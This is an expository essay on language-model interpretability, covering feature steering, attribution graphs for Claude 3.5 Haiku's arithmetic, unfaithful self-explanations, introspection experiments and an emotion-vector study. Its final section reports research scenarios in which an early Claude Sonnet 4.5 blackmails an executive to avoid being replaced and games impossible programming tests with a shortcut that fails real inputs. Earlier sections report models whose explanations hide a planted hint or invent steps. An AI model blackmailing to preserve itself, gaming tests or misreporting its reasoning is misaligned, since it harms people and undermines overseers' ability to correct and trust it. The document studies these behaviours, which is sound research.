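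Steering also doesn't show that the label is complete. The labels "Golden Gate Bridge" and "San Francisco landmarks" would both lead us to expect the model to talk more about the bridge, but not to claim to *be* the bridge.

Templeton and colleagues provide better evidence about ordinary use in another experiment, where they removed features instead of turning them up. They gave the model the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and set each active feature to zero in turn. The five features that did most to make "Sacramento" more likely than "Albany" were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the sentence was about his team's biggest rival instead, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. The features had their normal values until the researchers removed them, and the ones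 that mattered changed sensibly with the prompt.

The Lakers feature was the 70th most active in the sentence about the capital, and the California feature the 97th, so a researcher who looked only at the strongest activations would have missed both. Templeton and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked, and that for some other sentences they mostly found features for the input or output, with no interesting intermediate steps. The equivalent test for the bridge would be to ask an ordinary question whose answer depends on the bridge, remove the feature, and see whether the answer changes.

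### A route that the model does not normally use

Patching seems safer than steering, since it uses values from real inputs. But it can mislead too, as the same toy network showed. In general, the misleading direction has the form

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}).$$

The first part varies with the input but can't affect the output, while the second could affect the output but doesn't vary with the input. Patching along their sum uses the variation in the first part to change the second.

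Makelov and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 small, on the name task. They used a search procedure to find directions that seemed to carry the positions of the names, first in a layer of ordinary neurons and then in the residual stream. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

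| Activations replaced | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| Whole layer of neurons | −8% |
| Direction found in that layer | 46.7% |
| Part of that direction connected to the output | 13.5% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| Part of that direction connected to the output | 127.5% |

Replacing the whole layer also replaces the direction, yet it slightly *strengthened* the right answer. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction works by activating a normally dormant pathway. Many such directions can exist because the layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on later layers.

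Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They see it as a fact about how networks spread information across neurons, and argue that the test also rejects a direction everyone accepts. In the toy network, unit 3 carries the signal. Patching that unit from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives 5, as it should, but patching only the part of its direction that counts as connected gives 1.8. They add that the direction in GPT-2's neurons changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing.

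The point about unit 3 is good, so the drop from 46.7% to 13.5% proves little by itself. But it doesn't explain the result for the whole layer. Patching all three units of the toy network gives the expected 5, whereas patching all of GPT-2's layer has no such effect. The layer may contain two routes that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this but find it implausible, because similar directions probably exist in every layer of neurons between two communicating parts. As for the 4.2%, they reply that several components share this job, so one can matter without being able to change the answer alone.

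A pathway that no ordinary input activates can't help explain the model's ordinary behaviour. A sparse autoencoder feature is less likely to act through such a pathway than a direction found by searching for the largest effect on the output, because the autoencoder's training doesn't reward influence on the output. The risk returns if researchers try steering with many features and report only the ones that give striking results.

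### Steering with five hundred concepts

We can learn little about the other features on the list from the Golden Gate Bridge feature alone. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with other methods on two versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, using 500 concepts for each layer studied. One test was to detect a concept in a passage, and the other was to make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction.

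A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with scores of 2, 2 and 0 has an overall score of 0. This matters because stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions. For detection, the score is the probability that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it.

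| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

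Prompting beat the autoencoder at steering, but that is little evidence about explanation, because asking a model to mention baseball can work without revealing anything about what happens inside it. The last two rows are more informative. Choosing features with labelled examples made them much better at detecting concepts but no better at steering. The probe was also excellent at detection and poor at steering.

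Poor labels may explain some of this. The concepts came from automatic labels for the autoencoders' features, and Wu and colleagues say such labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract patterns. A mislabelled feature gets a low score because it is tested on a concept it doesn't represent.

To find better labels, Jørgensen and Hansen took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched features to the tags of the posts on which they were active. Steering with the 50 best matches from each forum worked much better than steering did in AxBench. For several forums it did about as well as the fine-tuning in AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

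The researchers had chosen features partly by how much each one affects the output. The results changed little when they dropped this criterion. Features picked only for being active on posts about a topic still usually made the model write about that topic. This is better evidence for the labels than the Golden Gate Bridge feature is, because it covers many features and nobody chose them for their effects.

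However, this is evidence about the best labels. The lists had about 131,000 features, and Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most 50 matches per forum. They also compared their results with a fine-tuning score from other concepts and layers. Prompting also did better with their labels, which suggests that the concepts were easier. But the autoencoder came much closer to prompting when they scored only whether the concept appeared.

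Jørgensen and Hansen think successful steering can confirm the true label of a feature. This goes too far, because steering can't distinguish between labels that imply the same effect, or show that the model uses the feature when nobody is steering it. They describe steering as "controlled damage", which is itself a good reason for caution.

### Features from random weights

If a method finds meaningful features in a network that has learned nothing, finding them in a trained network doesn't prove that the network learned them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested for this in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They fitted autoencoders to the trained models and to copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training, and others had new random weights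 with the same average and spread as the trained ones. As a control, they also ran the trained models on input that replaced each occurrence of a word with a new random list of numbers.

A language model then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. To score each label, the model used it to judge which marked words in a text really activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones, while the control stayed near chance. The scores were most similar for the larger models, and the random versions of the smallest models did noticeably worse than the trained ones.

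A random network can't complete a sentence, but it produces similar activations each time the same word appears. An autoencoder can pick out the word from those activations, so "the word *port*" is an accurate label for the resulting feature. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve the structure already present in text, or even make it sparser, and they leave open which matters more.

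They also found a measure that did differ between the trained and random models. It is low for a feature that responds to only one or two words and high for a feature that responds to many. In the trained models it rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers deal with more abstract things. In the random models, features tended to stay tied to particular words.

Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average label score isn't enough to show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned, and recommend that researchers routinely include random networks for comparison. They do not conclude that features from trained models are meaningless, or that autoencoders find nothing the model has learned. Such a comparison would probably show that the bridge feature was learned, because there is no reason to expect a random network to give similar activations to a photograph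 of the bridge and to its name in Korean. It might not show this for a feature for words beginning with "Port", even if that feature's label had a higher score.

### How many features are there?

Jørgensen and Hansen cite Paulo and Belrose's paper *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, which describes another problem. One autoencoder may learn a feature that another doesn't, although the model being studied hasn't changed.

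Which features appear also depends on the length of the list. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature on the shortest list corresponds to two features on the middle list and eleven on the longest. The longer lists also have earthquake features with no nearby counterpart on the shortest. Even the longest list has features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though the model can name them all.

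The training objective helps explain the splitting. In the two-neuron example, we could replace the bridge feature with two features that have the same direction, one active only for the Golden Gate Bridge and the other only for other bridges. The reconstruction and the penalty would not change. If the two kinds of bridge gave slightly different activations, separate directions would reduce the error, so a longer list would tend to split them. Whether the model "has" one bridge feature or two therefore depends partly on the length of the list.

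"San Francisco" and "Alcatraz" can both be accurate labels, like the two descriptions of a nerve cell. But the splitting undermines the idea that a list of features is an inventory of the model's basic parts, and makes identifiability harder to avoid as a question.

### Rules that no feature stands for

Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disputed that idea more generally in a 2024 essay, *The "Strong" Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*. He accepts that networks store some features as directions, but argues against the strong hypothesis, which is that everything a network does can be understood in terms of such features. He uses an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which someone who knows a chess program well says it thinks it should get its queen out early. The description is useful and accurate, but no part of the program represents that rule. The tendency results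 from how the program's parts work together.

A complete list of what the program explicitly represents would not include the rule. The example shows only that this can happen, not how often it happens in language models. But it means that if researchers find no feature for a behaviour, they can't assume the behaviour has no cause inside the model. They also need to know how the features interact, as Templeton and colleagues accept when they say that a satisfactory analysis would involve circuits.

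Other researchers doubt that a concept always corresponds to a straight direction. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a small model that predicts the next image of a car in a valley. The activations for the car's possible positions lie along a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along this curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hills. When they moved the activations in a straight line between two points on the curve, the image became garbled or the car jumped to a different place.

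The circles in the modular addition network show why. A straight line from one number to the number opposite passes through the centre of the circle, which doesn't stand for any number. Adding a fixed direction to the activations also moves them in a straight line, so it can take them off the circle.

Goodfire also found a curve in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder split it into features with labels such as 'words beginning with "Hor"', "the word *correlation*" and names of the parties in legal opinions. Each label may fit its own feature, but none mentions rhyme. The post gives no figures for how often this happens, and Goodfire accepts that autoencoders are useful for breaking a model down at scale.

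It isn't clear whether landmark features form anything like a curve in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they show signs of some larger arrangement. The features closest to the Golden Gate Bridge feature include those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for attractions such as the Isle of Skye are further still. If the model uses these distances, for instance to work out what a visitor could see on the same day, then a list of labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge" leaves out information the model uses.

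## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and how it says it does

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, answers "95" when asked to add 36 and 59. In one conversation, a researcher then asked how it had got that. The model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9, which is the method children learn at school. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how the model arrives at 95 and found a different method.

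### A rough total and an exact last digit

The model uses several paths at once. One estimates the rough size of the total, with features for numbers around 36 and around 60 activating a feature for totals around 92. Another handles only the last digits. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for totals ending in 5. The paths combine late in the network to give 95, the number around 92 that ends in 5.

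Lindsey and colleagues call the 6-and-9 feature a *lookup table* feature, because it works like an entry in a memorised table. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, show why the model needs such entries. A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, which we can call p and q. Suppose one feature tried to detect totals ending in 5 directly. It would have to respond to both 6 + 9 and 2 + 3. But

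$$[p(6)+q(9)] + [p(2)+q(3)] = [p(6)+q(3)] + [p(2)+q(9)].$$

If both brackets on the left are large enough to activate the feature, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also respond to 6 + 3 or 2 + 9, and neither total ends in 5. So the model needs an intermediate step that picks out particular pairs of digits.

The 6-and-9 feature also activates in texts that contain no plus sign. In one table of astronomical measurements, a period starts at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number is probably 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence for the label, because a feature for the look of a written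 sum would be unlikely to affect the date of a citation.

### The replacement model

Most of Haiku's neurons respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute for them. A *cross-layer transcoder* resembles the sparse autoencoder that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but it learns to do the neurons' work instead of rewriting their activations. It looks at what goes into each layer and predicts what the neurons there will output, using only a few features at a time. Each feature can contribute to its own layer and all later ones. If $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the prediction for layer $\ell$ is

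$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where the weights $W_{\text{dec}}$ translate features into neuron outputs. Putting these predictions in place of the neurons gives a *replacement model*. The one for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average word or piece of a word.

The substitute is far from perfect. Ameisen and colleagues also built one for a smaller, 18-layer model. After they filtered out the easy test prompts, its most likely next word matched the original's on only 50% of the rest. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the smaller model's substitute and 21.7% for Haiku's.

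The researchers correct these mistakes for each prompt they study. At each layer they add an *error term*, the difference between the neurons' actual output on that prompt and the output predicted from the features. They also fix the attention heads' scores at their values from the original model. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt.

From it they draw an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the input words, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

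$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

the activation of s times the weight between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The researchers keep those that matter most for the answer, and then group similar features by hand into boxes with labels such as "the sum ends in 5".

The boxes and labels therefore depend on human judgement. *ADAG* (2026), which describes an automated way of grouping and labelling, points out that earlier findings relied on people interpreting the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues admit that when they had only text examples, they mistook a 6-and-9 feature for one that detects totals ending in 5. They could correct the mistake by checking the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but nobody can check every possible input for a feature about refusing harmful requests.

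### Where the graph and the model part ways

The corrected replacement model matches Haiku's answer on a given prompt by construction, because its error terms make up any difference. Suppose a neuron in Haiku outputs 10 and the features predict 8. The error term is then 2, and the two models agree. If a researcher suppresses an earlier feature, the neuron's output might drop to 3 and the features' prediction to 4. The error term stays at 2, so the replacement model gives 6 instead of 3. A graph of the replacement model therefore explains Haiku only to the extent that the two models respond to changes in the same way.

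Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of the same change in the original model and in the replacement model used to build the graphs. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer. The graphs were still useful for guessing which features affect which, since the influence they implied had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablating features in the original model. The researchers use the graphs to form hypotheses, which they then test on the original model.

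For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed groups of features in Haiku by setting them to the negative of their usual values. Suppressing the features for either last digit weakened the whole last-digit path and left the features for totals around 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the features for rough size did the reverse. The method produces some of this pattern automatically, because it holds part of the network fixed while it applies the change, so they give most weight to effects on the model's answer.

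Those effects are less conclusive than they look. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. But the school method also gives 98 for 39 + 59, so this result is not evidence against carrying. The simple story doesn't fully explain the result either. It would predict 88, which is closer to 92 than 98 is, so Ameisen and colleagues have to attribute the leading 9 to other signals about size. When they suppressed "ends in 9" instead, the model answered 91, although the same reasoning (6 + 6) would give 92.

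The better evidence against carrying is that suppressing the last digits hardly changed the rough total. If the model carried, its tens digit would depend on the ones column. A stronger test would be to replace the feature for last digits 6 and 9 with one for 1 and 2. If the model carried, it would then have nothing to carry and should answer 83, but if it combined a rough total near 92 with a last digit of 3, it should answer 93.

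Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. Many of the failures involve attention. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. When the model received a disguised request for malicious software, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

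### Four identical pairs of stockings

People also give wrong accounts of how they reached an answer. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but when asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position. When the researchers suggested that position might have affected their choice, virtually all denied it.

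Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and instead answer "why" questions from shared ideas about what counts as a sensible reason. Quality counts as a sensible reason for choosing stockings, unlike their position on the right. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson cited studies in which people who had only heard about a situation guessed the same causes that people in it had reported.

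Haiku's account of its sum fits this description well. Someone who knew nothing about its features would also have guessed that it carried the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data and to do sums by a separate process, so nothing ensured that the two would match. They checked that the wording of the question had not caused the mismatch. In the conversation where the model claimed to have carried the 1, the graph for its answer contained the same features as the graph for the bare sum.

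The model's account is partly right, since it does rely on a memorised fact about 6 and 9. Carrying also justifies the answer, but Davidson's distinction implies that a reason can justify an answer without having produced it. Even when a model writes out its steps before answering, they may not match its computation. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, the model wrote out a calculation first, but it had started from a target answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it.

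Sometimes the sensible reason for an answer is also the one the model used. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a case in which Haiku read about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a headache and nausea, and had to suggest one other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. A doctor would ask about these because her symptoms point to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, and the path to the answer in the graph passed through features for that diagnosis. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features, the model's first suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits the alternative diagnosis of a bile duct or gallbladder problem.

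Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people often report the causes of their judgements correctly, because the real cause is often also a plausible one. A correct report is therefore weak evidence that the speaker had any special access to the cause. If Haiku had carried the 1, its account would have been true, but it might still have been a guess. To find out whether a report is more than a plausible guess, researchers have to change the cause and see whether the report changes too.

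### A hint that the explanation leaves out

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested whether language models' explanations of their answers mention a cause that the experimenter controls. The models answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions twice, once as written and once after a sentence claiming that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. With this hint, three models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The models then had to explain their answers. In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of explanations attributed the answer to the expert, and in the fourth, 6.4% did.

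This resembles the stockings case, except that the cause is stronger. But the model might use information about the hint when it writes its reasons and never mention it, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models for signs that the hint affected how they wrote their explanations.

The most instructive test used a direction in the activations that recorded very accurately which option the expert had named, accounting for 95% of the variation in one model. Changing the activations along this direction while the model explained itself had a clear effect, larger than changing them along random directions of a similar shape. Many interpretability studies would have ended with that comparison. Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction by the same procedure after scrambling the labels, so that it could not carry information about which option the expert had named. Changing the activations along this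 direction had 61% to 76% as large an effect as changing them along the original one.

The proposed standard is to subtract one from the other:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0),$$

where $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of the real intervention and $\Delta(I_0)$ that of the matched meaningless one. The difference also has to be reliable, and the two interventions have to change the activations by similar amounts. None of the three kinds of evidence that Eftekharizadeh tried met this standard in the three main models. The fourth model passed on one measure, but the changes being compared were of unequal size.

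Eftekharizadeh's verdict is "not established", which is weaker than saying that the explanations ignore the hint, since other parts of the models might carry its influence. The models are also small, and the work is a single-author preprint. The finding about what the models leave out doesn't depend on interpretability methods, and it is enough to show that users can't rely on such explanations to mention even a very strong influence on the answer.

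### Asking a model about a concept someone has planted

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found a case in which a model's reports do depend on its internal state. To get a direction for a word's concept, Lindsey recorded the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by that word, then subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, asked whether it noticed anything, and added the direction for one of 50 words while it replied.

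Claude Opus 4.1, which performed best along with Opus 4, detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, so it could not have learned the concept from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also did not make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. Guessing can't explain these results, since a model that guessed would rarely name the right concept and would sometimes report an injected thought when there was none.

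Lindsey requires a report to be both accurate and *grounded*, meaning that it would have been different if the state it describes had been different. Haiku's account of carrying is inaccurate. The reports in the successful trials here meet both requirements, but only about the presence of a thought and its topic. Opus 4.1 also described injected thoughts as feeling intense or out of place, and Lindsey warns that it may have made up such details.

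Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on why a model did something. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. Normally the model called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on the earlier activations, and not just on whether the word fit. But Lindsey had written the word himself in both versions. With the injection, the model's account of where the word came from was false, even though it was grounded in a real internal state.

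Other teams have since found similar effects in other models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with large open models. The models could often tell that something unusual had happened but could not reliably say what it was. When they guessed wrongly, they tended to name common, concrete things such as apples, much as people fall back on plausible reasons. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found no false alarms across a range of prompts, and detection was best when the model played the assistant it had been trained to be. They conclude that the ability comes largely from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers can also train for it directly. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion weights learned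 to name injected concepts, including ones it had not seen in training.

All these experiments concern what is in the model's activations, not how the model gets from one step to the next. Nisbett and Wilson made the same distinction for people, who may know what they are thinking about without knowing what led them to think about it. A model that can report an injected thought about volcanoes may be no better at reporting how it adds.

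### Turning activations into words

Researchers can also translate the model's activations into words instead of asking the model. The simplest method, the *logit lens*, treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer, which gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. It works poorly in early layers, where the model stores information in a different format.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a correction called the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. It is based on how a small change to the activations at one point would affect the last layer, there and at later points in the text. Averaged over a thousand prompts, this gives a table of numbers for each layer,

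$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the activations in layer $\ell$ at position t in the text, and t′ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying a set of activations by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model produce, now or later.

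The list is easy to read, but the lens produces a list for any activations, including those in the first third of the network, where the words are mostly meaningless. So the researchers tested the list by intervention. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and the model then answered "Soccer". When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

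This is unsurprising, since the lens picks out directions by their effect on the output. The researchers also split an independently measured direction for a concept into two parts. One was a combination of a few J-lens directions, which accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, and the other was the remainder. They then repeated the exchange with each part on many categories. Exchanging the small part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the large part. Most of what the model stores about a concept therefore seems to have little direct effect on what it reports.

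The lens also reveals steps that the model never writes down. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Swaps like this worked on 70% of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the answers directly took effect only in later layers, so the spider direction probably did not just encode the answer 8. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

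Two further experiments show that a model's report can differ from the rest of its behaviour. In the first, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model read the question. When asked to name the language, it answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish.

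The second experiment used text broken into lines of roughly equal length. To continue such a text, a model has to keep track of how many characters fit on a line, and Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in about the right place. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not change where it broke lines. When the researchers asked the model how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens and it answered 46. The same swap changed this answer to 65. So a model may use a quantity in one form and report it in another, and an intervention can change the report without affecting the behaviour.

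Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49, and the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. The model might therefore be able to report truthfully that 21 was an intermediate result. If it adds as Haiku does, it would have more trouble reporting how it got 21 from 4 and 17, because the lens has one direction for each item in the vocabulary, and "a total around 92" is not in the vocabulary. But the lens may also work less well for numbers. Exchanging one number word for another often failed to change the answers to questions about them, and the researchers can't yet tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the part that the lens picks out, or stores them there along directions that the lens misses.

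## Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5: explaining conduct by states of mind

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) explains a language model's behaviour by a motive, as people usually explain blackmail, rather than by a method, as they usually explain a sum. The researchers found directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. When they strengthened the direction for "desperate", the model became more likely to blackmail someone and to cheat on programming tasks.

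### From stories to directions

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud". They had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters feel each emotion, ran the stories back through the model, and recorded the activations. From these they derived a direction for each word, which they call an *emotion vector*. Similar emotions had similar vectors.

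They then ran the model on a large collection of other documents, and each vector was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. Since a vector might do this just by responding to emotional words, they also used prompts in which only a number changed. In one, a user says how much Tylenol (a painkiller) they have taken and asks for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active.

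In another test, the model chose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The vectors' activations strongly predicted its choices. Steering with a vector while the model read an option also changed how much the model preferred that option, and vectors for pleasant emotions made options more attractive.

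The vectors track whichever emotion matters most to the text at that point, rather than a lasting mood. So when the model writes a story, they track the character's feelings.

### Blackmail and cheating

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads emails revealing that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, which blackmailed 22% of the time across a set of similar scenarios. The released version rarely blackmails.

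The "desperate" vector first became active when the model read the executive's email begging a colleague to keep quiet. It became active again as the model wrote its reasoning, and peaked when the model noted that it had seven minutes left and decided on blackmail. Steering with this vector raised the blackmail rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it.

The second test used programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. In one, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. It noticed that the test lists all shared a property that allowed a shortcut. For example, if every list were evenly spaced, like 2, 4, 6, 8, the function could multiply the number of entries by the average of the first and last, which gives 4 × 5 = 20. This is fast but fails on unevenly spaced lists such as 1, 2, 9, where it gives 15 instead of 12.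 The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed. Again, steering with "desperate" increased cheating and steering with "calm" reduced it.

### The effect and the motive

These results support two claims to different degrees. The causal claim is that activity along a certain direction makes blackmail and cheating more likely. The interpretive claim is that the model did these things out of something like desperation.

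The evidence for the causal claim is good. Changing the activations changed the rates, and "calm" had the opposite effect to "desperate", so the size of the disturbance alone is unlikely to explain the result. As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, though, amplifying a direction doesn't show how much the model depends on it without steering. To explain the original 22%, we would want to know whether removing the direction from those runs prevents the blackmail.

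The interpretive claim easily meets Weber's first demand, because it makes sense of what the model did. Steering seems to meet his second demand, for causal evidence, but it shows only that the *direction* has an effect, whatever it is called.

Anthropic limits its interpretive claim to *functional emotions*, meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on human emotions and driven by representations of emotion concepts. It adds that none of this shows whether language models feel anything or have subjective experiences. The caveat is necessary because calling someone "desperate" normally implies a good deal about how they feel, which none of the experiments measured.

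### Replacing the word with a number

If the researchers had called their vector "direction 88" instead of "desperate", every measured effect would be the same. It would still become more active after each failed test, and steering with it would still raise the rate of blackmail. The word "desperate" adds to the explanation only if it helps people predict cases they couldn't predict from the number alone.

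In some cases, knowing the emotion word for a vector helps predict what the vector does. The researchers made the vectors from stories about characters, and if they had known one only as number 88, they would have had no reason to try it on an email assistant facing replacement. Someone who knew that a vector stood for "afraid" could have guessed that it would respond to a dangerous dose of a painkiller. The test with 64 activities is stronger evidence, because the words sort many vectors into pleasant and unpleasant in advance, and this ordering predicted which way steering would move the model's preferences.

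Other results fit the emotion words only in hindsight. Turning down the "nervous" vector increased blackmail, as though the model had lost its hesitation. But if blackmail had decreased, we could have said that a less nervous model has less reason to make threats. Abel's anxious farmers present the same problem, because their behaviour would have made sense whether they married more or less.

Moderate steering with the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which threw away its leverage. Anger might explain this, since furious people do similar things. But strong steering with any vector might damage a model's planning, in which case anger would be irrelevant. Steering just as strongly with another vector, such as "proud", would help to distinguish these explanations.

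The label "desperate" was a better guide to whether the model would cheat than to how its reasoning would read. Turning up "desperate" increased cheating as much as turning down "calm" did. With "calm" turned down, the model cheated with outbursts in capital letters and open remarks about whether to cheat. With "desperate" turned up, its reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. Someone told only that the model was desperate would probably have expected outbursts. People can be quietly desperate, so this result doesn't refute the label.

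Anthropic defends psychological vocabulary by arguing that describing the model as acting "desperate" refers to a specific, measurable pattern with demonstrable effects on behaviour. This is true if "desperate" is just a name for the pattern, but then a number would identify it just as well. If the word means more than that, the extra meaning needs its own evidence.

The paper suggests adding examples of resilience and composure under pressure to the text that models learn from. Only the psychological description gives a reason to expect that stories about people who stay composed in a crisis would make a model cheat less on programming tasks. If these stories reduced cheating and equally well-written stories about something else did not, that would be good evidence that the description covers more than the original experiments.

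### Emotions or situations

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method can't distinguish a representation of an emotion from a representation of a situation that usually goes with it. Desperate people tend to be in desperate situations, and people describe situations in emotional language, so a direction that represented "running out of options" would also become active on stories about desperate characters. The original study concedes that details of the stories' settings may have partly affected its vectors, but *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* says this understates the problem.

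Steering doesn't settle the question, because it can work through an overlap between two directions. Suppose that later layers of a model respond to being trapped, and that in a space of two dimensions the direction for this is $s = (0.6, 0.8)$. The "desperate" direction is $e = (1, 0)$. Steering by an amount $\alpha$ along $e$ changes the activity along $s$ by

$$\alpha\,(e \cdot s) = 0.6\,\alpha.$$

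So steering with "desperate" affects the model's behaviour, even though the later layers respond only to $s$. If the overlap were 0.1 instead of 0.6, the same steering would do very little. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* also predicts that steering will work where situations and emotions are strongly correlated.

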